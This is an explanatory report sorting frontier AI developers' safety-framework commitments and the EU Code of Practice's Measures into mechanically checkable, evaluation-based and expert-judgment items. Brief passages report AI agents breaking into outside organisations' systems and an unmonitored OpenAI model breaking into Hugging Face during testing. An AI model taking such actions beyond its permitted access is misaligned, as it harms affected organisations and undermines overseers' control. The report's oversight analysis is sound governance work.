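# Which frontier AI safety commitments can be checked mechanically and which need human judgment

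## The commitments and the people who have to check them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have made public promises about severe risks from those models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A commitment is one statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however strong or weak the verb. Most commitments appear in safety frameworks, which companies write for themselves, or in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign.

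### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a first company piloted it that September (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

Governments then promoted the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company planned to stay below them. If no protection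 could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen companies. METR's list did not include the other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai). Some of the published frameworks also left out things the companies had agreed to in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. The framework from Cohere, one of the sixteen, had neither. Most risk management of this kind was still voluntary in early 2026, though *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

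The core of a framework is usually an "if-then" commitment. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. In METR's excerpt of Amazon's framework, when evaluations show that a model has crossed a "Critical Capability Threshold", the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". A checker has to find out whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the team applied the safeguards, and the second answer depends partly on what counts as "appropriate". OpenAI is stricter about timing. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

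### The EU Code and its legal weight

The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code") is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025).

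The Code has ten numbered Commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Signatories commit to:

1. adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework;
2. identify the systemic risks of a model, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models;
3. analyse those risks;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are;
5. put safety mitigations in place;
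6. protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access;
7. send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, a Model Report on why the model's risks are acceptable;
8. assign responsibility for these risks inside the company;
9. report serious incidents;
10. keep documentation, and publish summaries where necessary.

Each of the ten is a heading for more detailed "Measures", and a single Measure can contain a dozen separate promises.

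The Code is backed by Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The article requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing power. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under these duties. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code of Practice, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. Article 55 also binds providers that have not signed, including Meta, which announced that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

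Article 55 allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. However, the objectives of the Code of Practice, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission also states, in a question-and-answer page updated in July 2026, that the Code "does not impose obligations". Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only to providers who comply with harmonised standards, so CSET overstated the Code's legal weight when it described signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity".

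According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Since August 2026, that enforcement can include fines. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act by other adequate means, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may withdraw at any time. A checker therefore can't treat a missed Measure as automatically a breach of the Act, or a clean record under the Code as proof of compliance with the Act.

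### Thresholds, evaluations and mitigations

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protection. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The Code's equivalent is the "systemic risk tier". Signatories must define their tiers by what models can do, make them measurable, and set at least one above anything the model has yet reached. METR found that xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks for its thresholds, whereas Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative ones to stay flexible while the science is young.

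An evaluation is an experiment on a model or system whose result bears on a commitment. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), Anthropic ran uplift trials in biology, which measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task. It also ran the model on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, which shows what the model can answer by itself.

A mitigation is anything a company does to lower the risk. A filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent is a safety mitigation, and so is releasing a model only to vetted users. Encrypting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a security mitigation, because a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot run the model without the key.

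### Adherence and adequacy

Adherence is whether a company did what its framework says. Adequacy is whether what the framework says is enough to keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a company's safety framework promises one test of every new model before release, to check whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The company runs the test, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. Two months later it connects the model to web search and laboratory-planning software, but nobody tests it again because the framework requires only the test before release. The company has adhered fully to its framework, but the framework was inadequate. A rival with a much stricter framework might skip a promised test to meet a launch date, which would be a failure of adherence.

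*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) treats reviews of adherence and adequacy as separate and covers only adherence. The Code combines them in one assessment. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory assesses its own framework at least every twelve months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to believe that adequacy or adherence has materially weakened. For adherence, it records each instance in which it departed from the framework and explains why. For adequacy, it has to judge whether its measures suit the way it expects to develop and use models over the coming year.

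The Code also changes when a weak framework counts as a broken commitment. A company bound only by its own framework keeps its commitment by following it, even if the framework is weak. A signatory has also promised that its framework will be state-of-the-art and that it will proceed only if the risks are acceptable, so the same weak framework may put it in breach of the Code. A checker therefore needs to decide at the start whether to measure the company's conduct against the framework, the Code or Article 55, because the same facts can give a different answer under each.

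### Who checks, and what each can see

Five kinds of checker have some claim to do this work. Their access differs a good deal.

| Checker | Public text | Internal records | The model | The people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Yes | Yes, though often scattered across teams | Full access | Can interview and survey staff |
| Hired reviewers | Yes | What the company agrees to share | Only if the job includes testing | Interviews by agreement |
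| Regulators (in the EU, the AI Office) | Yes | Unredacted framework and Model Report; more on request | Can request access for evaluations | Disclosures from staff |
| Outside researchers | Yes | Normally none | The public product; more if the company selects them as evaluators | Whoever chooses to talk |
| Staff | Yes | Those their job covers | Depends on the job | Colleagues |

The company sees the most and has the most to lose from a bad result. But Homewood and colleagues point out that even inside the company, senior managers, the board and employees on other projects may not know whether the people running the framework follow it. One arrangement that satisfies the Code is to have systemic risk monitored by an executive who has no responsibility for research or products.

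Hired reviewers bring independence, but the company decides how far they can look. Homewood and colleagues sort what a reviewer might see into four kinds of information:

- structural, on how the company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts and public statements;
- procedural, such as internal reports and system documentation;
- operational, on how staff carry out the procedures, for example from interviews;
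- technical, such as codebases and monitoring systems.

In the most modest review the paper describes, a large accounting firm looks only at structural information and would know little more than a careful member of the public. The most thorough version adds subject experts and gives reviewers access to all four kinds of information. Companies have reason to limit access, since reviewers can leak or misuse what they learn. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to management. The research supporting that point, and the claim that reviews improve adherence, comes from auditing in other industries. Demand for this work is likely to grow because in September 2026 six US developers signed a White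 House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Code has separate terms for testing the model and for reviewing records. Signatories must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe, or an early search finds nobody qualified. They must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written-out reasoning and a version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

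The AI Office starts with documents. It receives a signatory's unredacted framework within five business days of the company's final approval, and normally the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read some of what the model produced, and they can ask for more. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office had used these powers for the first time, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, and followed a judgment that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*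 (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

Outside researchers mostly work from what companies publish, and the Code guarantees them little. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, a limit that CSET criticised. Public text can still show that something is missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Public text is much less useful for finding out what happened inside a company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve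 published frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Staff can know things that no document records, such as whether anyone listened to a worried engineer before launch. But each of them sees only part of the company, and they can lose their job for speaking up. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded information to the authorities. These are not strict requirements. The chairs who led the drafting thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for them.

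None of these checkers can examine everything. Even the AI Office, which has the strongest right to ask, has limited staff; in July 2025 the same chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A reviewer with four weeks and a folder of internal reports has to choose where to spend the time. Checking whether a Model Report arrived by release day means comparing two dates, which takes a few minutes. Testing whether a filter withstands determined attempts to bypass it requires access to the system and someone able to attack it. Judging whether a safety margin is "appropriate" for the risk requires a person who understands the risk and can defend the answer. Before any checking starts, checkers therefore need to work out which promises a rule can settle, which need a test, and which must go to an expert.

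## Dividing a company framework into single commitments and sorting them

A safety framework mixes promises with background, definitions, advice to other companies and descriptions of current practice. One sentence can also contain several promises that need different checks. A checker therefore has to separate out each commitment before deciding how to check it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example because its promises range from exact dates to matters of opinion. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and a web page last updated on 2 December still listed it as the current version (Anthropic, 2026).

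Anthropic brought five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026, so a checker should first note which version was in force when the conduct took place. Before 8 July, the company had to share unredacted copies of its Risk Reports (regular assessments of the danger from its models) with all staff who held regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. Giving a report to 300 people in a company of several thousand would satisfy the new rule but would have broken the old one.

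### Finding the sentences that bind the company

METR's survey of twelve frameworks groups their contents under nine common elements, and a checker can look for each one in a new framework and note which are missing. METR found that all twelve frameworks include deployment mitigations, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give some timetable for evaluations. Only seven deal with elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability during a test. The other two elements are the conditions for halting deployment and for halting development.

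A framework can include an element without committing the company to use it. METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but the sentence it quotes from xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them without breaking a commitment.

Much of Anthropic's policy is a table with three columns: dangerous abilities, Anthropic's own plans, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations, although they look like the strictest promises in the document. The plans column summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so counting them there as well would duplicate them. One of the most demanding promises is in an appendix, where Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong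 argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

Descriptions in the present tense are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* consists mostly of sentences such as "OpenAI maintains response teams" and almost never uses "will". It makes sense to treat these sentences as commitments for as long as they remain in the document, even though a company could call them descriptions rather than promises. OpenAI presents the document as its official framework under California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, and the law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework.

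### Recording the strength of each promise

The verb in a commitment determines what counts as a failure. Anthropic "will" publish Risk Reports at set intervals, so a missing report is a breach. It "will aim to minimize redactions", so a checker has to look for evidence of effort, such as drafts in which staff challenged a proposed redaction and got it removed. It "may" include additional models in a report, so leaving them out is not a breach.

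Searching for verbs by computer is risky because the same words can make one commitment stricter and another looser. Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews a Risk Report "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic", which is a ban. In a footnote to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an assessment "may not be conducted" for some low-risk releases, which lets the company skip it.

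How binding a commitment is can also depend on a sentence several pages away. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving its protections, but in the policy's introduction it describes those goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can therefore miss a goal without breaching the policy, but hiding the miss would be a breach because it promises to report whether it achieved each goal.

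### Splitting sentences and writing controls

A complete commitment has up to four parts:

- a trigger, the condition that brings the duty into force;
- an action, the thing the company will do;
- a deadline;
- a quality, the standard the action has to meet.

Many commitments lack one or more of these. Anthropic's promise to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust "regularly" has an action and a vague deadline, and no trigger. (The trust is an outside body with the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors.)

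The checker should split a sentence that joins two actions with "and" into two commitments, but treat actions joined with "or" as one commitment that can be kept in either way. For example, when a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic would keep this promise if it dropped a protection and reported the change, although the policy separately calls for "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from raising the risk much.

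Anthropic's paragraph on reports of noncompliance contains about ten separate commitments, including that staff can report anonymously, that they can choose between at least two recipients, that the company investigates promptly, that the board gets quarterly updates, and that nobody retaliates against the person who reported. Counting the recipients takes a minute, but finding out whether a manager passed someone over for promotion because of a report could take weeks of interviews, and two fair-minded investigators might still disagree.

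The last step before sorting is to translate each part into a control, a specific action or state that someone can check. For the quarterly updates, the control could be that the board's papers contain an update on noncompliance for every quarter. "Promptly" is harder to translate because Anthropic gives no deadline. A checker might write "opened an investigation within ten working days", but the deadline is the checker's addition. Additions like this belong in a separate column, next to the company's exact words, so that the company can dispute the number without disputing what happened.

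### The sorting test

For each part, the checker asks the following questions in order and stops at the first yes.

1. Would a rule written beforehand give every checker the same answer from the records? If so, the part needs only a mechanical check.
2. Would an experiment with a fixed protocol and a pass mark settle it? If so, it needs an evaluation.
3. If neither would, it needs expert judgment.

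This order starts with the method that takes the least effort and saves experts for the work that only they can do. The checker must also explain why a rule won't work before calling in an expert.

A rule has to settle the commitment itself, not something close to it. If checkers tested a report's candor by counting how often the word "risk" appears, they would all get the same number, but they still wouldn't know whether the report was candid. The answer to the records question is therefore no, even though everyone can apply the rule.

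A mechanical check also depends on honest records. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports but warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". If a company backdates a file, every checker who applies the date rule will get the same wrong answer. Checking whether records are genuine is a separate job, and the checker should note who created each record and who could have altered it.

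For evaluations, someone with expertise has to set the pass mark before the test. If a company promises that its filter will be "robust" but nobody has decided how many successful attacks would show that it isn't, testers can count the successful attacks but can't tell whether the company kept its promise. Once the mark is set, other people can run the test and read off the result, so a commitment can move from expert judgment to evaluation as the field agrees on pass marks.

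One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals needed all three kinds of check. By 1 January 2027, the company wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards). The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. The target date can be checked mechanically, and comparing the method with the bounty participants is an evaluation. But according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic planned to decide the result by asking whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". An expert has to judge that, because one severe jailbreak might or might not outweigh twenty minor ones. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. A checker could confirm from the dates that the announcement came before the deadline, but not that Anthropic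 had met the goal.

### Why independent checkers should agree

To call a commitment mechanical is to predict that people checking it separately will reach the same answer. This is easy to test by having two checkers assess the same commitment from the same records, without talking to each other, and comparing their answers.

Two checkers applying an incomplete rule for the interval between Risk Reports could disagree about whether a report was late. One might count from publication to publication, while the other counts between the dates up to which the reports cover Anthropic's models, each of which can fall up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic promises to "publish" at intervals, so the fix is to write "from publication date to publication date" into the control and have the checkers try again. If they still disagree after several such fixes, the commitment was never mechanical and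 should move to another group.

Evaluations need a looser standard, because repeated tests of the same model rarely give identical scores. Two teams that follow the same protocol should at least agree on whether the model passes. If they don't, the protocol may leave too much to the tester's judgment, or the true result may be too close to the pass mark for a test of that size to distinguish a pass from a fail.

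Some disagreement is normal when experts use their judgment, and it doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. Consistent agreement is more informative, because if five experts working separately keep giving the same answers for the same reasons, someone can probably write those reasons down as a rule.

Raw agreement between two checkers can mislead when most commitments are kept. Suppose both examine the same 100 commitments and each finds 90 kept. Even if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 82, with both calling 81 kept and one broken. If they actually agree on 86, that is only about four more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that gives (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

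Two checkers can also agree on a wrong answer. If they work for the same firm and have the same training and client, they may share a misreading, so it helps if one of them comes from outside the firm.

### Four promises from Anthropic's policy

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". This can be checked mechanically from publication dates, but the checker needs the exact days. Anthropic dated its first Risk Report February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is from August. If no other report came between them, the gap could be anywhere from just over five months to just under seven, so the months alone don't show whether Anthropic met the six-month limit. Someone also has to decide whether to enforce the three-month minimum. Read literally, it would make a report after ten weeks a breach, though an early report would probably harm no one. A sensible control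 tests only the six-month limit and records that choice.

Anthropic's first policy required it to run evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round three days late. It also called its definition of the interval ambiguous and lengthened the interval to six months. A mechanical check can detect a three-day delay, but it can't determine whether the delay mattered.

The promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with "at least 200" employees can also be checked mechanically. The checker counts the employees on the access list and confirms that the file they could open was the final, unredacted one. The checker can't tell from the count whether the 200 include people able to spot a bad argument. The earlier promise, to share the reports with all regular-clearance staff, was just as easy to check, by comparing the list of those staff with the access list. A commitment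 can therefore become weaker without becoming harder to check. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is sensitive enough to need a smaller circle, especially as the company grows.

Anthropic also intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". The word "intend" makes this an aim, and it specifies only the qualities the reports should have. An experiment could test part of "informative", for example by asking readers what they had learned from a report. Judging candour requires an expert with access to internal documents, who must compare what Anthropic published with what its staff believed at the time and decide whether the differences were reasonable.

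Anthropic's commitment to external review has the most parts. The company promises to complete a full review with at least one outside reviewer whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

| Part | What Anthropic promises | Control | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The report covers a "highly capable" model | Experts decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research | Expert judgment |
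| Trigger | The report is "significantly redacted" | Someone who has read both versions decides whether readers of the public one can still assess the conclusions | Expert judgment |
| Action | At least one outside reviewer completes a full review | A public review exists and addresses each topic that the policy lists | Mechanical |
| Deadline | The reviewer gets the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust | The dates of the two messages are at most seven days apart | Mechanical |
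| Deadline | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt | The written request contains that deadline | Mechanical |
| Quality | The reviewer has "significant experience" and reasons to be candid | Experts assess the reviewer's past work and sources of income | Expert judgment |
| Quality | The reviewer has no financial interest in Anthropic | Signed declarations and ownership records show none | Mechanical |

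A conditional commitment is only as easy to check as its hardest part. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report with several redactions and no review follows. Anyone can confirm that there was no review, but proving a breach also requires showing that the model was highly capable and that the redactions were significant, and both of those need an expert. Exact deadlines don't help, because they apply only if a review was required.

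Sometimes the records are enough to avoid the difficult questions. If the public report has no redactions, this clause requires no review, however capable the model is. If Anthropic has commissioned a full review, nobody has to decide whether one was required. The expert on triggers is needed only when the report has redactions and the review is missing or incomplete.

Anthropic promises only to ask the reviewer to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so a late review would not by itself put Anthropic in breach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, more than two months after the end of August, but those dates alone don't show that Anthropic broke its commitment. The clause may not have applied to the August report at all.

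Only someone who has seen the redacted material can judge the redactions. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and a checker with both versions can confirm this by comparing the files, but it is harder to judge whether the missing material was important. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers of the public text know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

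In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a type of training, for all models at least as capable as one called Sol. A checker can confirm from training logs whether monitoring ran on a given model, but deciding whether a new model is as capable as Sol before anyone has fully tested it requires the same kind of judgment that OpenAI got wrong with the unreleased model.

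### The same test on five other companies

OpenAI has two current documents. OpenAI (2026) described the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as an explanation of how its practices fit new laws, and called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the "foundation" of its approach. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the company was still using it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework is 3.1, from April 2026.

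In the table below, the first OpenAI entry comes from the Preparedness Framework and the other two from the Frontier Governance Framework. The Meta, Microsoft and xAI entries use the wording that METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since. Some entries are thresholds that trigger other commitments. The labels in the last column are this report's own, not the companies' or METR's.

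| Company | Commitment | What a checker would examine | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its Safety Advisory Group "reviews and approves these threat models" | A dated approval for each threat model | Mechanical |
| OpenAI | Before deployment, models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" | Test logs, then scores against levels set in advance | Mechanical for whether the tests ran; evaluation for the result |
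| OpenAI | If the remaining risk is too high, the model "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Whether the risk was acceptable, then the release date | Expert judgment |
| Google DeepMind | It assesses critical capabilities "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model | The dates of the assessment and the release | Mechanical, unless the company relies on its exception for low-risk releases |
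| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches an alert threshold, "we will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" (its critical capability level) | The alert result, then the record of the assessment | Evaluation if the alert is a test score; expert judgment if it rests on expert opinion |
| Google DeepMind | For a model with dangerous capabilities, mitigations have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level" | The company's reasons and the evidence behind them | Expert judgment |
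| Meta | If a model reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | Whether any mitigation could have worked, then the training logs | Expert judgment |
| Meta | Its lower thresholds are "defined in terms of the level of uplift a model provides" | A trial comparing people with and without the model | Evaluation once there is a protocol and pass mark; expert judgment until then |
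| Microsoft | Risk from weapons of mass destruction is low if the model "responds with information that is already publicly available" | Answers to a fixed set of questions, compared with public sources | Evaluation |
| Microsoft | The same risk is high if the model gives an expert "meaningful uplift" towards a novel threat | Trial results, and whether the gain was large enough to matter | Expert judgment |
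| xAI | Its framework "outlines the quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" | Whether the document contains them | Mechanical |
| xAI | These are measures that "xAI may utilize" | Nothing, since xAI is free not to use them | None |

The mechanical entries mostly concern whether something happened, such as an approval, a test or an assessment before release. Whether a model may go ahead usually depends on how someone interprets a word such as "acceptable". Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, called it an improvement but criticised it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

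Some of these promises would be easier to check if they specified quality in more detail. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards mostly didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. That conclusion is too strong for the framework as a whole, since the approval of threat models is a real and checkable duty. But it is a fair criticism of the promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, which doesn't define how much is sufficient.

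xAI and Microsoft show why checkers should record strength separately from the kind of check. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but in the sentence METR quoted, xAI doesn't promise to apply it. Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" is hard to judge, yet Microsoft presents its ratings as the basis for decisions about mitigations and deployment. A count of mechanical commitments would favour xAI, for a sentence that leaves it free to do nothing.

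### Two entries that careful readers could sort differently

Anthropic's "highly capable" trigger could reasonably go under mechanical checks. A model qualifies if "we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research, which is roughly the point where AI could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Read literally, the trigger is the company's conclusion, so a checker only has to look for a dated record of one. Similarly, a report counts as "significantly redacted" if the chief executive, the board, the trust or the officer in charge of the policy judges that it is.

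Events in November 2026 exposed a problem with the literal reading. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, said with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's research and the system card concerns a single model. But read literally, the commitment could then mean that Anthropic has met the threshold and still has no "highly capable" model, so it does not yet have to commission a review.

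Expert judgment is the better label, because otherwise Anthropic could avoid the duty by never writing down a conclusion. Its definition of "significantly redacted" also refers to what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, and that outside standard would be pointless if only the company's opinion counted. Informed people also disagree here. After a review with extensive access to private data, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A checker can still record, as a separate mechanical item, whether and when Anthropic wrote down a conclusion. If experts think the threshold has been crossed but Anthropic has no record of concluding so, the review should include both findings.

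How to sort OpenAI's pre-deployment tests is disputable for another reason. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but it writes that the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". One reader could sort the decision as an evaluation with a pass mark because the levels are set in advance, and another could sort it as expert judgment.

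OpenAI treats some of its tests as able to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but not to prove that it has. If a model scores well below the threshold on a sound test, the evaluation can settle the question. If it scores above the threshold, experts have to look at other evidence, such as attempts by skilled people to get dangerous help from the model. A low score can also need expert review if there are signs that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The table therefore classifies only the tests as an evaluation, and a checker should add a separate entry, under expert judgment, for the decision that follows them.

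## The EU Code of Practice sorted measure by measure

The Code gives every signatory the same text, whereas company frameworks differ in wording and can change several times a year. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out 32 numbered Measures under ten Commitments. The table below applies the sorting test to each Measure.

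The sorting is this report's own and does not come from the AI Office or the Code's drafters. Each cell gives only the main points, and the test column assumes that someone has set a protocol and a pass mark.

| Measure | A rule can settle | A test can settle | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Create a framework | It contains the listed items, and the company approved it at least two weeks before release | – | Whether it is "state-of-the-art" |
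| 1.2 Carry it out | Evaluations took place at each trigger point; a full risk assessment came before release | – | Whether the trigger points suit the model; whether results called for a deeper assessment |
| 1.3 Keep it up to date | Each update has a changelog, version number and date | – | Whether it is still state-of-the-art and suits the risks |
| 1.4 Send it to the AI Office | Unredacted access within five business days of approval | – | – |
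| 2.1 Identify risks | The list includes the four risks that the Code specifies | – | Which other risks belong on it |
| 2.2 Write risk scenarios | Each risk has scenarios | – | Whether there are enough, in enough detail |
| 3.1 Gather background information | The company gathered some for each risk | – | Whether it searched widely and deeply enough |
| 3.2 Evaluate the model | Evaluations cover each risk and include open-ended testing | What the model can do; whether a second team gets the same result | Whether the methods are state-of-the-art and suit the risk |
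| 3.3 Model each risk | A risk model exists and builds on the scenarios | – | Whether the method is state-of-the-art |
| 3.4 Estimate each risk | An estimate covers both probability and severity | – | Whether the method is state-of-the-art |
| 3.5 Monitor after release | Outside evaluators have free access; the criteria for choosing them are public | – | Whether the monitoring is "appropriate" and the number of evaluators "adequate" |
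| 4.1 Set and apply acceptance criteria | Each specified risk has tiers based on what models can do | Which tiers the model has reached | Whether the tiers and safety margin keep the risk acceptable |
| 4.2 Decide whether to proceed | A recorded finding that the risks are acceptable came before release | – | Whether the company does enough when a risk is, or soon will be, unacceptable |
| 5.1 Put safety mitigations in place | – | How often attacks get past them | How robust is "sufficiently robust" |
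| 6.1 Set a security goal | The goal names outside attackers and insiders | – | Which other attackers the company should expect |
| 6.2 Put security in place | The listed protections are in place | Whether a hired attacker can get in | Whether a substitute protection does the same job |
| 7.1 Describe the model | The Model Report has each listed item, such as the system prompt | – | Whether the detail is in proportion to the risk |
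| 7.2 Give reasons for proceeding | The report has a justification and the conditions that would overturn it | – | Whether the justification holds |
| 7.3 Document the assessment | At least five samples from each relevant evaluation | – | Which evaluations are "relevant" |
| 7.4 Attach outside reports | The report includes those available, or explains why no outsider tested the model | – | Whether confidentiality justifies leaving one out |
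| 7.5 Report changes in the wider risk landscape | – | – | What the AI Office needs to know to understand them |
| 7.6 Update the Model Report | The most capable models get an update every six months | Whether the model's abilities have changed | Whether events have undermined the justification |
| 7.7 Send it to the AI Office | Access by release day | – | Whether a company that wants extra time is acting in good faith |
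| 8.1 Assign responsibility | Named people or bodies hold each role | – | Whether the arrangement suits the company and its risks |
| 8.2 Provide resources | Management oversaw the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power | – | Whether they are enough |
| 8.3 Promote a healthy risk culture | – | – | Whether the culture is healthy |
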